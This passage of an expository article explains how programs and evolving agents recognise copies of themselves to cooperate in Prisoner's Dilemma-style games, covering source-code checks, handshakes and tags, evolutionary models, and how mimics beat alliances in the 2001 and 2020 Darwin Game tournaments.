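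Howard noted that someone could insert a single extra space in a line of the BASIC program and make the same change in the data. This is enough to start a new clique, because the new program recognises its own copies but not the original, and the original rejects it.

The variant does worse if the space is added only to its instructions. Its data still describe the original, so it cooperates with the original and rejects its own copies.

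| Variant | Earns from the original | Original earns | Earns from its own copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space added to instructions and data | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Space added to instructions only | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The variant in the second row makes the same move as the original against every possible partner. It runs the same decision procedure, so it is a copy in the sense used so far, but the original exploits it. Nakayama proves that every self-recognising program has such variants and calls them self-sacrificing. They exist because many different source texts produce the same behaviour, and CliqueBot accepts only one of them.

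Text comparison therefore has a β of 0 but a high false rejection rate α wherever copies differ in their wording. Mimics still can't invade, because the ratio β/(1 − α) stays at 0 as long as some copies match. However, false rejections reduce cooperation between copies. In a large population divided into ten equal cliques, each agent meets a member of its own clique one time in ten, so it earns 0.2 on average instead of 2.

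Selection would eventually remove the smaller cliques. If two cliques make up shares s and 1 − s of the population, their members' average payoffs are 2s and 2(1 − s), so the larger clique grows. Selection doesn't help designers who each submit one program and play once.

### Agreeing on a text

Designers who can talk beforehand still have to choose a text, and they may want different ones. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support, as a program equilibrium, any outcome that independent choices can produce and that gives each player at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the most they can secure when everyone else tries to hold their payoff down, which is 0 in the donation game.

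For example, both players might submit the same program, which defects if the two programs differ. If they match, it always cooperates when playing for the first player and cooperates half the time when playing for the second. The first player then earns 0.5 on average and the second earns 2.5. The first player can't do better by switching programs alone, since any other program earns at most 0. The identical programs can act differently because Tennenholtz's language lets a program look up which player it is playing for.

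The theorem gives no reason to expect one of these texts over another. If one designer favours the equal split and the other favours the unequal split, they will submit different programs and both will earn 0.

One remedy is to give each program a list of source codes it will cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues say this only patches the problem. The designer must list only programs that would cooperate in return, so designers still have to anticipate one another. The listed programs need not resemble the one that holds the list. Howard describes two programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves. Their cooperation does not depend on similarity, but it is as secure as CliqueBot's because each can detect any change to the other.

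### Accepting variants that behave alike

Rice's theorem, another result in computability theory, rules out the more natural test of accepting every program that behaves as CliqueBot does, however it is written. No program can decide, for every program it might meet, whether that program behaves in a given way. A check can examine particular features of the text, but it will always miss some equivalent programs.

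Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* proposes a partial solution based on padding. The designer picks a few instructions that have no effect, and the program accepts any text made up of a common ancestor followed by any number of these instructions. With two such instructions to choose from, there are 1,024 accepted versions with exactly ten padding instructions. A program can check a partner by removing the padding and comparing what remains with the ancestor.

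All the padded versions cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, so the group is as stable as a single CliqueBot and as closed to outsiders. Two groups with different ancestors still defect against each other, and no program can recognise the members of all such groups. Nakayama shows that recognising them is harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether a given program will ever stop.

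### Wrapped programs

Contributors to an online forum discussed a version of the contest in which the organiser gives each program its own text along with its partner's, so no program needs quining. One contributor described a wrapper that runs CliqueBot but gives it CliqueBot's text in place of the wrapper's own.

Against any partner, the wrapper makes the move CliqueBot would make. It therefore cooperates with CliqueBot, but CliqueBot defects because the wrapper's code has extra lines. Two wrappers defect against each other, because each cooperates only with a program whose text matches CliqueBot's. This is the self-sacrificing variant again, and someone could produce it by accident, for instance by adding a few lines to CliqueBot that record its games.

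Whether the wrapper is the same program as CliqueBot depends on which inputs we consider. In the contest, they respond identically to every partner. But an experimenter could tell them apart without reading their source code, by giving each a false text as its own source. CliqueBot would then check whether its partner's source matched the false text, while the wrapper would still check for CliqueBot's real source.

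Another contributor proposed a program that runs whatever code its partner has submitted, in the hope that any CliqueBot would take it for a member of the clique. The trick fails, because CliqueBot reads the text of a program that runs other programs, and that text is not its own. It can even backfire. If the impostor runs CliqueBot's code as if CliqueBot were facing itself, the code finds a match and the impostor cooperates, earning −1. If it supplies its own text as the partner's instead, the code returns defection and both earn 0. (In the second case it is responding to what its partner would do, the approach that FairBot and simulation-based programs develop.)

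The forum discussion also produced a test for whether a program relies on comparing texts. The tester rewrites the program in two ways that leave its behaviour unchanged, then runs the two versions against each other. Rewritten CliqueBots defect because each still checks its opponent for the original text. A program that recognises its partners by exchanging signals could still cooperate, because rewriting can leave the signals unchanged.

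### What the proof takes for granted

The equilibrium proof works because the text CliqueBot compares determines its partner's move. In Tennenholtz's model, one trusted computer receives and runs both programs, so there is little opportunity for a program to behave differently from its compared text. A real contest or market may offer several ways to change a program's behaviour without changing that text.

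One way to exploit the source-code check is to change something outside the text. If a program reads a settings file, its owner can make it defect by editing the file. Howard prevents this by counting any stored data as part of the program. But a program that keeps a record of past games then counts as a different program after every game and stops matching its twin.

To avoid this, Howard suggests comparing only the subroutine that each program uses to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs could then differ in almost every other respect, including the records they keep, and still recognise each other by this subroutine, which Howard calls a "gene" for the game. But a mimic could keep the subroutine and reverse its answer afterwards, or include it and never call it. The check would have to establish that the subroutine determines the move, and by Rice's theorem no method can do that for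 all programs.

Abbreviated comparisons have a similar weakness. To save time, a check might compare only a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the text. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so someone who writes a defecting program and keeps altering a comment in it will find a match after about that many attempts, which takes a computer seconds. In a 2020 programming tournament, one entrant defeated a clone check that other programs relied on, as a later section describes.

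Even a comparison that covers every line can fail if it ignores something that affects how the program runs. A designer may ignore spaces so that trivial edits don't stop copies from recognising each other. But in Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine whether that line depends on a condition. Consider a program that starts with its move set to "cooperate". If the texts differ, it adds one to a counter and then changes the move to "defect". Removing the spaces before that last line makes the line run every time, so the program always defects. A check that strips out spaces finds no difference between the two versions and accepts the mimic. The same text can also behave differently on two machines if it calls a shared library that one owner has altered.

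The hardest condition to guarantee is that the program a player displays is the one that plays. LaVictoire and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial feature of their setup, and Nakayama confines the analysis to "honest players". Tennenholtz adds that the shared computer might only compute the moves, without authority to carry them out, so a player whose program returns "cooperate" would still have to carry out that move. Without a trusted party to run the programs and enforce the result, a defector can store CliqueBot's text and display it on request, which passes every comparison and makes β equal to 1.

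## Recognising a copy by a signal or tag

Agents that can't read one another's source code may still be able to recognise copies by a handshake or a tag. A handshake is an opening signal or sequence of moves that agents of one type use to identify each other. A tag is a visible mark, such as a colour, that doesn't itself make an agent cooperate. Both are much quicker to check than a program but easier to fake, because an agent can display either one regardless of its policy.

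### The secret handshake

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, considered a population in which everyone defects and nobody signals. A mutant then appears that sends a signal, which doesn't reduce its payoff, and cooperates only with partners that send the same signal.

At first the signal identifies copies perfectly, because only the mutants send it. Each mutant earns 2 when it meets another (again with b = 3 and c = 1) and loses nothing to the defectors, so the mutants spread as soon as two are present.

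The signal has to be one the defectors don't already use. Heller and Mohlin (2020), in *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, credit this point to Wärneryd and Schlag, among others. Suppose each defector sends one of K messages at random and ignores the messages it receives. A mutant that always sends the first message, and cooperates only with agents that send it, will help one defector in K. It does better than the defectors only if mutants already make up more than 1/(2(K − 1)) of the population. That threshold is half the population with two messages, but only half a percent with 101, which the mutants could reach by chance.

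### Imitators and the cycle of handshakes

Once handshakers are common, another mutant can send their signal and defect against everyone. Every handshaker accepts it, so the false acceptance rate β is 1, above the invasion threshold of 2/3. The imitator therefore spreads until nobody cooperates. Robson concluded from this that a population can reach cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma temporarily but not permanently.

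Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied what happens after that. Their handshakers pay a cost to signal before each round. If the signal costs 0.1, the payoffs per encounter are as follows:

| Most of the population | They earn | Mutant that can replace them | Mutant earns while rare | Mutant earns once common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
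| Silent defectors | 0 | Handshakers | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Handshakers | 1.9 | Imitators, who signal and defect | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| Imitators | −0.1 | Handshakers with a new signal | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Imitators | −0.1 | Silent defectors | 0 | 0 |

The first handshakers are at a slight disadvantage, because they give up some payoff to send a signal that hardly anyone answers. They have to reach 5% of the population by chance before selection favours them. Selection favours imitators from the start, because even the first one gets a higher payoff than the handshakers around it.

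After the imitators have taken over, signalling still lowers everyone's fitness but no longer brings any help. Silent defectors can invade because they avoid this loss. Handshakers with a different signal can also invade, and they get started more easily than the original handshakers did. Signalling lowers their fitness no more than it does for the imitators around them, so a lone one is at no disadvantage, and it gains as soon as it meets another of its kind. The population then cooperates again until someone imitates the new signal.

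In their 1999 working paper, Wiseman and Yilankaya report that cooperation occurs half the time on average as the probability of mutation goes to zero. In the published version (2001), they say only that it occurs "a positive fraction of the time", so the figure of one half is best treated with caution. It makes sense that the fraction stays above zero. When mutations are very rare, the population spends almost all its time waiting for the next successful mutant, and making every mutation ten times rarer lengthens the wait under both cooperation and defection by the same factor.

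Wiseman and Yilankaya also simulated the model with more frequent mutations and found that cooperation could last for long periods. It did best when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and the gain from defecting alone was small. To their surprise, raising the payoff for defecting alone sometimes increased cooperation.

### Games in which imitation does not pay

The imitator wins because, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns more than cooperating with it. In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the other's move. In the Stag Hunt, the standard example, two players who both cooperate earn 5 each, and two who both defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 0.

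Handshakers can invade a population of defectors here too. They earn 1 from defectors, the same as defectors earn from each other, and 5 from other handshakers. But an imitator that sends the signal and then defects earns only 3 from a handshaker, while cooperating would earn it 5, so it gets the full benefit of the signal only if it also follows the handshakers' policy. Robson therefore found that in games of this kind, a signalling mutant can permanently displace a stable but inferior way of playing.

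*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) compared the two games in simulation. In each generation, 1,800 agents paired off at random. Each agent sent one of 100 signals, which cost up to 0.5, and chose its move based on the signal it received. The Stag Hunt had the payoffs above, and the Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

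In the Stag Hunt cooperation became almost universal, and the population settled on a narrow range of cheap signals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma some cooperation survived, but the most common outcome was that one agent cooperated while its partner defected. The dominant signals kept changing, because any signal that attracted cooperation soon attracted exploiters too. (These agents don't compare the partner's signal with their own, so they may help senders of a signal they never send themselves. Recognising copies is only one of the rules they can evolve.)

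### Why a tag adds no cooperative equilibrium

For two designers who each submit one agent, tags don't help at all in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* illustrates this with a game in which each player submits a tag, which is a number from 1 to 100, and a policy. The policy gives a probability of cooperating for every tag the partner might have. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, both players defect. The proof takes four steps:

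1. Suppose player 2's policy cooperates with some probability q above 0 when it sees player 1's tag.
2. Let player 2 keep the same tag but switch to a policy that always defects.
3. Player 1's policy depends only on the tag it sees, so it cooperates exactly as often as before. Player 2 gets the same help and saves qc on average.
4. Player 2 has gained by switching, so the original submissions were not in equilibrium. The same argument applies to player 1.

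Step 3 relies on the tag staying the same when the policy changes. It would fail for CliqueBot, because changing CliqueBot's policy also changes its text. Economists call messages like these tags cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. Adding more tags or replacing them with a long password doesn't change the argument, because player 2 already has the right tags or password.

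The argument also rules out stable cooperation in a population if a defector with the cooperators' tag is available, since it always earns more than they do. In an evolving population, such a defector first has to arise by mutation, and by the time it has spread, cooperators with another tag may have appeared elsewhere. Cooperation can then continue even though no single tag supports it for long.

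### Tags with a range of tolerance

In 2001 Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod published an influential model of tagged agents in a well-mixed population, where any agent can meet any other. Each agent had a tolerance and a tag on a continuous scale, and it helped partners whose tags differed from its own by no more than its tolerance. Offspring inherited both traits, with occasional mutations. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (McAvity, Bristow and colleagues, 2011) summarises the model and the debate that followed.

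Cooperation in the model could reach high levels, when most agents had similar tags and low tolerance. But it rose and fell in what researchers call "tides of tolerance". Suppose an agent with tag 0.50 and tolerance 0.05 meets one with tag 0.52 and tolerance 0.01. The tags differ by 0.02, which is within the first agent's tolerance but not the second's, so the first helps the second and gets nothing back. Less tolerant mutants therefore spread, and cooperation falls. Eventually a more tolerant group arises around a different tag, and cooperation recovers.

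Roberts and Sherratt objected in 2002 that agents with identical tags had to help each other, since even a tolerance of zero includes an exact match. A mutant with zero tolerance and a slightly unusual tag can exploit everyone around it, but its offspring inherit the tag and have to help one another, so every successful exploiter founds a new group of cooperators. When Roberts and Sherratt let agents refuse partners with identical tags, cooperation disappeared.

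The original model therefore says little about whether tags can withstand defecting mimics, because it leaves out mimics that defect against their own kind. According to McAvity and colleagues, later work found that cooperation can predominate even with such mimics if tags mutate faster than strategies. The computer scientist David Hales, who also simulated tagged agents, put this condition into the title of a paper, *Change Your Tags Fast!*

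### How quickly cooperators must change tags

Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, worked out how quickly new tags have to appear. Their model has a well-mixed population and K possible tags. Each agent has a tag and is either a cooperator, who helps everyone with the same tag, or a defector, who helps nobody. At each step, one agent compares its payoff with another's and is more likely to copy the other if the other earns more. Occasionally an agent mutates instead.

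In one simulation, 50 agents played a game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. They all began as cooperators with a red tag. Red defectors took over after about 1,200 steps, and cooperation returned at about step 4,500 among agents with a blue tag. Blue defectors invaded around step 6,000. A single cooperator with a new tag did only as well as the defectors, so cooperation recovered only after chance produced a few more cooperators with the same tag.

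The analysis assumes that mutations are rare enough for one type to take over before the next mutant appears, and that payoff differences have only a weak effect on who copies whom. Two kinds of contest between cooperators and defectors then matter. In each, the type with the higher total payoff from one partner of each type has the advantage:

| Contest | Cooperator's total | Defector's total | Cooperator's advantage |
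|---|---|---|---|
| Both types have the same tag | (b − c) + (−c) | b + 0 | −2c |
| The types have different tags | (b − c) + 0 | 0 + 0 | b − c |

Let u be the rate of mutations that change only the strategy and v the rate of those that change strategy and tag together. Same-tag contests arise in proportion to u and different-tag contests in proportion to v. In a large population, cooperators are therefore more common than defectors over time if v(b − c) exceeds 2uc, or

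**b/c > 1 + 2u/v.**

With b = 3 and c = 1, this requires v to be greater than u. A defector must turn into a cooperator with a new tag more often than a cooperator turns into a defector with the old one. (The formula assumes that mutations in both directions are equally frequent.)

Whether that is realistic depends on how agents acquire their tags and strategies. In one of Traulsen and Nowak's models, people imitate each other and sometimes try something new. If a mutation is equally likely to produce any combination of tag and strategy, v is K − 1 times u, and the condition becomes b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1). The benefit must then be more than three times the cost with two tags, more than twice the cost with three, and more than 1.02 times the cost with 101. Extra tags help here because cooperators can start again with a different tag, although the number of tags made no difference to the two-player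 equilibrium.

The result is much less favourable if separate genes determine tag and strategy. Changing both then takes two mutations at once. Suppose ten bits encode the tag, one encodes the strategy, and each bit mutates with probability 0.001. Even with 1,024 possible tags, the benefit would have to be about 200 times the cost.

Traulsen and Nowak also consider a single gene that affects both strategy and tag. Suppose n bits determine the strategy and L of those also affect the tag. The condition is then b/c > (2n − L)/L. If half the strategy bits also affect the tag, the benefit must exceed three times the cost, and if all of them do, any benefit greater than the cost is enough. The overlap helps because a mutation in a shared bit changes the tag along with the strategy. New defectors are then less likely to keep the old tag, and new cooperators more often start with one that nobody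 is exploiting.

These conditions concern long-run averages, so even when they are met, defectors can take over any particular tag and cooperation may be absent for long stretches. The cycle also depends on the defectors with a given tag dying out, so that a cooperator can later use that tag safely. In a very large population, or one where every type keeps reappearing by mutation, a few defectors with each tag are always present. New cooperators then can't establish themselves unless the benefit of help is large enough to compensate.

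### Graded recognition and loosely linked genes

In the model above, agents either share a tag or don't. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (Kroumi, 2026) models a chance of help that falls gradually as agents become less alike. Each agent, whether cooperator or defector, has a position on a grid that represents its visible traits, and mutation moves an offspring one step. Defectors never help, while a cooperator helps a partner d steps away with probability e^(−sd), where s measures how sharply it discriminates. When s is 0.5, a cooperator helps 61% of the time at one step and 37% at two. When s is 3, it helps only 5% of the time at one step.

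The benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs always falls as agents discriminate more sharply, so exact matching works best. The ratio also falls as the number of traits increases. Kroumi finds that cooperation does poorly when visible traits rarely mutate and when strategies mutate often, which agrees with the earlier point about fast-changing tags.

In this model, strategy and visible traits mutate independently, which looked unpromising in Traulsen and Nowak's analysis. The difference probably comes from how many types exist at once. Traulsen and Nowak assume that one type takes over before the next mutant arrives. In Kroumi's large population, mutants keep arriving and many combinations of traits exist side by side. Some cooperators' traits are always mutating away from those of the defectors that exploit them, without requiring a change of strategy.

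Jansen and van Baalen reached a related result in 2006 for agents that interact with their neighbours. One gene determined an agent's tag, and another determined whether it helped neighbours with the same tag. As McAvity and colleagues describe the model, cooperation was fairly stable as long as offspring did not always inherit the two genes together. Cooperation also increased with the number of tags.

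A tag identifies cooperators perfectly only if defectors cannot have it, as in the original green-beard idea in biology. When defectors can have any tag, inheriting the genes for tag and behaviour together only keeps a successful mimic's tag attached to its defection. A looser link helps because it lets cooperators pick up tags that few defectors have. In a spatial population, many tags can also coexist, so defectors who acquire one of them can exploit only part of the population.

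McAvity and colleagues removed the comparison with an agent's own tag. Their agents occupied a 200-by-200 grid and played against their eight neighbours. Each agent inherited a tag and a list of tags to cooperate with, and the list treated its own tag like any other. Even so, when perception was perfect and cooperation required little sacrifice, the surviving agents cooperated only with neighbours that shared their tag. Parents and offspring live close together, so an agent that helps neighbours whose tag is common nearby is usually helping its relatives.

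Without mutation, about 90% of moves were cooperative when the cost was less than a quarter of the benefit, even with only one tag. Part of the cooperation in such models therefore comes from the spatial arrangement and not from the tags. The number of tags mattered at higher costs. When the cost was more than half the benefit, cooperation disappeared with one, two or four tags. With eight tags, it was high on average but varied greatly between runs.

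In *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations*, a more recent spatial model, Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han (2025) used the Snowdrift game, where it is better to cooperate with a defector than to defect as well. They left some sites on the grid empty. Here, by contrast, unconditional cooperators largely displaced agents that helped only their own tag when there were many tags, cooperators gave up little by helping, and the empty sites were not too tightly clustered. Unconditional cooperators are less vulnerable in this game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the result doesn't carry over directly to that game.

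### Handshakes in the repeated game

Two agents that play many rounds can use their first few moves as a signal, or handshake. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) found in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* that strategies can evolve handshakes without anyone designing them.

The study tested 164 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by pairing them in populations of 2 to 14 agents. In each step, every agent played every other. The simulation then chose one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaced an agent chosen at random. This continued, without mutation, until only one strategy was left. The study measured a strategy's success as an invader by its chance of taking over the population when it started with one agent, and its success as a resident by its chance of eliminating a single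 invader.

Knight and colleagues trained three of the strategies specifically for this contest, using an evolutionary algorithm. Each was a finite automaton with 8 or 16 states. The algorithm kept the variants that most often took over when they started as half the population, averaged over 150 opponents. Two of the three, TF1 and TF2, evolved a handshake:

- TF1 cooperates twice, then defects once. If its partner does the same, it cooperates from then on, but it retaliates if the partner later defects.
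- TF2 cooperates once and defects twice when it meets a copy, and the two then cooperate.
- TF3 has no handshake. It cooperates with any cooperative partner and tolerates a few defections before defecting for the rest of the match.

The library of existing strategies also included two with handshakes that people had designed. Collective Strategy cooperates once, then defects once, and cooperates with partners that do the same until they defect. The other, simply called Handshake, keeps cooperating after a successful opening even if its partner then defects. In populations of 14, these strategies ranked as follows among the 164:

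| Strategy | Has a handshake | Rank as resident | Rank as invader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | yes, designed | 1 | 23 |
| TF1 | yes, evolved | 2 | 46 |
| TF2 | yes, evolved | 3 | 30 |
| Handshake | yes, designed | 6 | 49 |
| TF3 | no | 13 | 16 |
| Always defect | no | 102 | 101 |

Thirteen TF1 agents eliminated a single invader with an average probability of 0.997. If the invader had been equally fit, the probability would have been 13/14, or 0.929. Residents with a handshake do well because they cooperate with one another and with almost no one else. Each resident therefore has twelve cooperating partners, while a lone invader earns little from them.

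The same strictness makes these strategies less successful as invaders. A lone TF1 agent meets only strangers, and by defecting early it loses the cooperation of those that retaliate. The best invader in populations of 14 was an automaton trained to maximise its total payoff in tournaments. It took over with an average probability of 0.21, compared with 0.07 for a neutral strategy. Knight and colleagues report that the most successful invaders generally don't defect first.

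A handshake needs at least one defection, because a long run of cooperative moves doesn't distinguish a copy from any other cooperative partner. Defecting in the first round is risky, since some strategies punish that especially harshly. The evolved openings delay the defection by a round or two. Two TF1 agents lose only one round of mutual cooperation per match, and two TF2 agents lose only two.

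### Noise and mimics of the handshake

Random errors could make a handshake much less reliable. If each move has a 1% chance of coming out wrong, two TF1 agents have about a 6% chance of at least one error in their six opening moves. With a 5% error rate, this rises to 26%. Such errors raise the false rejection rate α, so copies defect against each other.

Knight and colleagues did not test how the ranks change with noise, but they suggest that it may make handshakes brittle. TF1 and TF2 evolved handshakes when trained without noise, while TF3, trained with a 1% error rate, evolved none. This fits their suggestion, but TF3 also had fewer states and trained in a smaller population, so noise may not be the reason. They also cite earlier work in which a strategy with an error-correcting handshake resisted invasion well in a noisy environment.

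The high ranks also depend on which invaders were available. The contest had no mutation, so no new strategy could evolve to exploit TF1's handshake. TF1 faced only the strategies in the library, and just one of these, Prober 4, established cooperation with it, after about 20 rounds.

A purpose-built mimic could do much better, at least against strategies that check only once. Suppose a match continues for 100 rounds after the handshake, with the donation game's payoffs. Two copies earn 200 each in those rounds. A mimic that completes the opening and then always defects earns 300 from Handshake, which keeps cooperating regardless. It earns only 3 from Collective Strategy, which stops cooperating after the first defection. A subtler mimic could earn 201 by defecting only in the final round. Knight and colleagues excluded strategies that use the length of a match, so this mimic did not take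 part.

Adami and Hintze encountered the problem in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2013) while studying a different group, the zero-determinant strategies. These choose each move with probabilities that depend on the previous round. Some can fix the opponent's long-run average payoff, whatever the opponent does. In a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the paper's main example holds every opponent to an average of 2 per round.

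A zero-determinant strategy fails in evolution because it holds down the scores of its own copies as well as those of other opponents. It beats Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, by about 2.45 to 2 in each match. But two Pavlov players earn 3 each when they meet, while two zero-determinant players earn only 2 each, so Pavlov drives them to extinction.

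Adami and Hintze then gave the zero-determinant players a tag, so that they could cooperate with each other and treat everyone else as before. Tagged players earn 3 from each other and 0.75 from unconditional defectors, while the defectors earn 2 from tagged players and 1 from each other. The tagged players win if they start with more than 20% of the population, but they need more than 69% if their opponents can also recognise and cooperate with each other.

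Players could also recognise each other by their moves, but that requires remembering more than the last round. Adami and Hintze warn that either method is vulnerable to mimics and that any advantage from it is likely to be short-lived. An outsider has a strong incentive to acquire the tag. Even if it intends to cooperate, having the tag raises its payoff from 2 to 3 per round. If the tagged players cooperate with anyone who has the tag, an outsider that acquires it and defects earns 5 while they earn nothing. The tagged players would then have to agree on a new tag.

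## Clone alliances in two programming tournaments

In each of two programming tournaments, held in 2001 and 2020, a group of entrants agreed that their programs would cooperate with one another and attack everyone else's. The programs recognised one another by an opening signal in 2001 and by comparing source code in 2020. In both tournaments, the winner was a program from inside the group that imitated its cooperating members.

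### The Darwin Game

Both tournaments used a format called the Darwin Game. Each entrant starts with 100 copies of a program, and the organiser pairs all the programs at random, so a program often meets its own copies. Each pair plays a long match, and on every turn both programs name a number from 0 to 5 at the same time. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, each program scores the number it named; otherwise, neither scores. An entrant's share of all the points in a round becomes their share of the programs in the next round, and whoever has the most copies at the end wins.

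Serious programs mostly named 2 or 3, which gives these scores per turn:

| | Partner names 2 | Partner names 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Program names 2** | 2 | 2 |
| **Program names 3** | 3 | 0 |

Two programs cooperate fully by alternating between 2 and 3, so that one names 3 whenever the other names 2 and each averages 2.5 a turn. A program attacks by naming 3 on every turn. It earns 3 a turn from a partner that names 2 and nothing from one that also names 3. Attacking therefore earns more than cooperating only against some partners, unlike defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each partner either always names 2 or always names 3, an attacker averages more than 2.5 only when more than five in six partners name 2, since 5/6 of 3 is 2.5.

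### The signal of 2001

Zvi Mowshowitz entered the first tournament as a student and described it in 2017, so the figures below are from his memory. The tournament was the last game in a college class on rational choice. About thirty students explained their programs to the professor, who wrote the code. Each match lasted 102 turns, and the tournament ran for 200 rounds.

Mowshowitz's *The Darwin Pregame* (2017) describes how a student named David used the class mailing list to assemble a large alliance. Members' programs would open with 2, 0, 2. If the partner did the same, they would cooperate, and otherwise they would name 3 for the rest of the match. The members expected that if enough people joined, the alliance would wipe out the other players and share the victory.

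After the first round, a large group of programs had fallen from their starting score of 100 to about 98. Mowshowitz had about 109, and three players, including David, had risen to around 130. These three had sent the signal and cooperated with their allies as agreed, but they had also cooperated with outsiders.

The gap arose in games such as those against Mowshowitz's own program, which kept alternating 2 and 3 when a partner attacked. An ally that named 3 every time scored on only half the turns, so it averaged 1.5 points a turn and held Mowshowitz's program to 1. A mimic that alternated with the program averaged 2.5, as did the program itself.

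The loyal allies were too few to wipe out the outsiders, and they died off slowly at first and then faster. Many outsiders died off too, including cooperators that had scored nothing against the alliance. Before long, only the programs of Mowshowitz and the three mimics were left. These all cooperated, so the result depended on how efficiently they did it. David finished fourth, and Mowshowitz was slowly losing ground when the game ended, so one of the other two mimics won.

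Mowshowitz had expected to beat the mimics because they were still sending the signal. Two programs that both open with 2, 0, 2 score 4 points each in three turns, while perfect alternation would average 7.5. The loss is only 3.5 points out of a possible 255, but it recurs in every round. Mowshowitz never saw the mimics' code and is not sure why this loss didn't make them lose the game.

### What might have saved the first alliance

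An alliance of this kind can win if it is large enough and enough outsiders give way. One reader of *The Darwin Pregame* modeled a pool with three types of program: allies, cooperators that give way when attacked, and cooperators that answer an attack by naming 3. The allies won when the three types started at 28%, 31% and 41% of the pool, but died out when the split was 28%, 30% and 42%.

Even when the allies go on to win, they start out scoring less than the outsiders. If we ignore the opening turns, the allies average 0.28 × 2.5 + 0.31 × 3 = 1.63 points a turn, while outsiders that give way average 2.36 and those that resist average 1.80. But the allies' attacks hurt the resisters most, so the outsiders that remain are increasingly those that give way. If enough allies survive until then, attacking begins to benefit them.

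Mowshowitz thought the alliance would have won in 2001 with roughly two more loyal members. By that estimate, it would have won if the three mimics had submitted the agreed program. It might also have won if more outsiders had given way, or if members had opened with 2, 5, 2. Two allies score nothing on a turn when both name 5, just as when both name 0, but an outsider can't score against an ally that names 5.

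Someone could also have pointed out beforehand that anyone who cared about winning would send the signal and then cooperate with outsiders too. The other members were furious with David, but Mowshowitz considered the betrayal utterly predictable. A reader of *The Darwin Pregame* predicted it before Mowshowitz published the outcome, and added that the allies could hardly punish such a mimic without giving up their cooperation with one another, because the mimic treats them exactly as a loyal member does.

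Mowshowitz guessed that if the same group had played again, nobody would have trusted an alliance unless its members could enforce the agreement outside the game.

### The CloneBot check of 2020

The second tournament took place on the online forum LessWrong. Its organiser, under the pseudonym lsusr, set out the rules in *The Darwin Game* (2020). Programs could now read their opponent's source code and had access to the round number. A program paired with a copy of itself automatically scored 2.5 per turn. The 54 programs included some deliberately weak ones that the organiser had added.

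A user called Vanilla_cabs argued that the 2001 alliance had failed because it could not enforce its strategy, and proposed an alliance that would do so by comparing source code. Each member would submit a program called CloneBot, which would cooperate fully only with opponents whose code matched its own. Vanilla_cabs claimed that nobody could cheat this check.

The equilibrium proof for CliqueBot requires comparing the whole program, but CloneBot compared only part of it. Members with identical programs could only tie, and each of them wanted a chance to win. Vanilla_cabs therefore gave every member a free section to fill in as they liked, and the check ignored what that section did. It would run only from round 90, by which time the alliance expected to have eliminated everyone else.

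The free section also made a handshake unnecessary. Two clones used differences between their free sections to decide which would name 3 first, so they could alternate from the first turn. Against outsiders, CloneBot often gave way in the first ten rounds and then became steadily more aggressive until round 60. Two members planned a second alliance inside the first. Each of their programs would search the other's free section for a line of film dialogue and, if the line was there, keep cooperating after round 90.

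Not everyone wanted to join. A user named Measure called the alliance a bad equilibrium, because everyone would prefer that it didn't exist but each would do better to join once it did. Measure also asked prospective members how surprised they would be if someone got past the code check and defected from the group.

At least three of the ten people who signed up were planning to do so. An early version of the check ignored everything after the start of the free section, so a member could end that section and redefine one of CloneBot's functions further down. Python uses the later definition, so the program would have matched the other clones and then behaved differently. Vanilla_cabs knew about this flaw and left it in to see who would report it. Three members saw the code early, and only Lanrian reported the flaw. Taleuntum and philh kept quiet because they hoped to exploit it. Vanilla_cabs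 then fixed it, and neither Taleuntum nor philh found another.

The third was Multicore, who had joined specifically to get hold of the code.

### How Multicore passed the check

The final check tidied up both programs' text, then required everything before the free section to match exactly and every line after the section began to start with at least eight spaces. Python groups lines by their indentation, so the eight spaces kept each line inside the free section and prevented anyone from adding a new definition below it.

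The check tidied the text by splitting it into lines with Python's standard splitlines function, then rejoining them with ordinary line breaks. Multicore discovered that splitlines also splits at an obscure character called the group separator, which the Python interpreter doesn't treat as a line break when it runs the program.

This difference let Multicore turn most of CloneBot into a comment. The interpreter ignores comments, and each one ends at the next line break. Multicore took CloneBot's code and replaced every line break with a group separator, starting at the first comment in the function that chooses a move, so the rest of the code became part of that comment.

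| Part of Multicore's program | In the check | When the program ran |
|---|---|---|
| Opening lines | Matched CloneBot | Ran as in CloneBot |
| Rest of CloneBot, joined by group separators | Matched CloneBot line by line | Ignored as one long comment |
| Free section | Only the indentation mattered | Chose every move from the first round |

Multicore took more than eight hours to find this, including time spent reading Python's source code, whereas a mimic in 2001 only had to copy three numbers. In both cases, the mimic passed every time once it had the right feature, so the false acceptance rate was 1. Before the games began, philh put the chance of any clone betraying the alliance at 5%, and later called that figure embarrassing. The estimate was low for a group in which several skilled programmers could keep trying until something worked.

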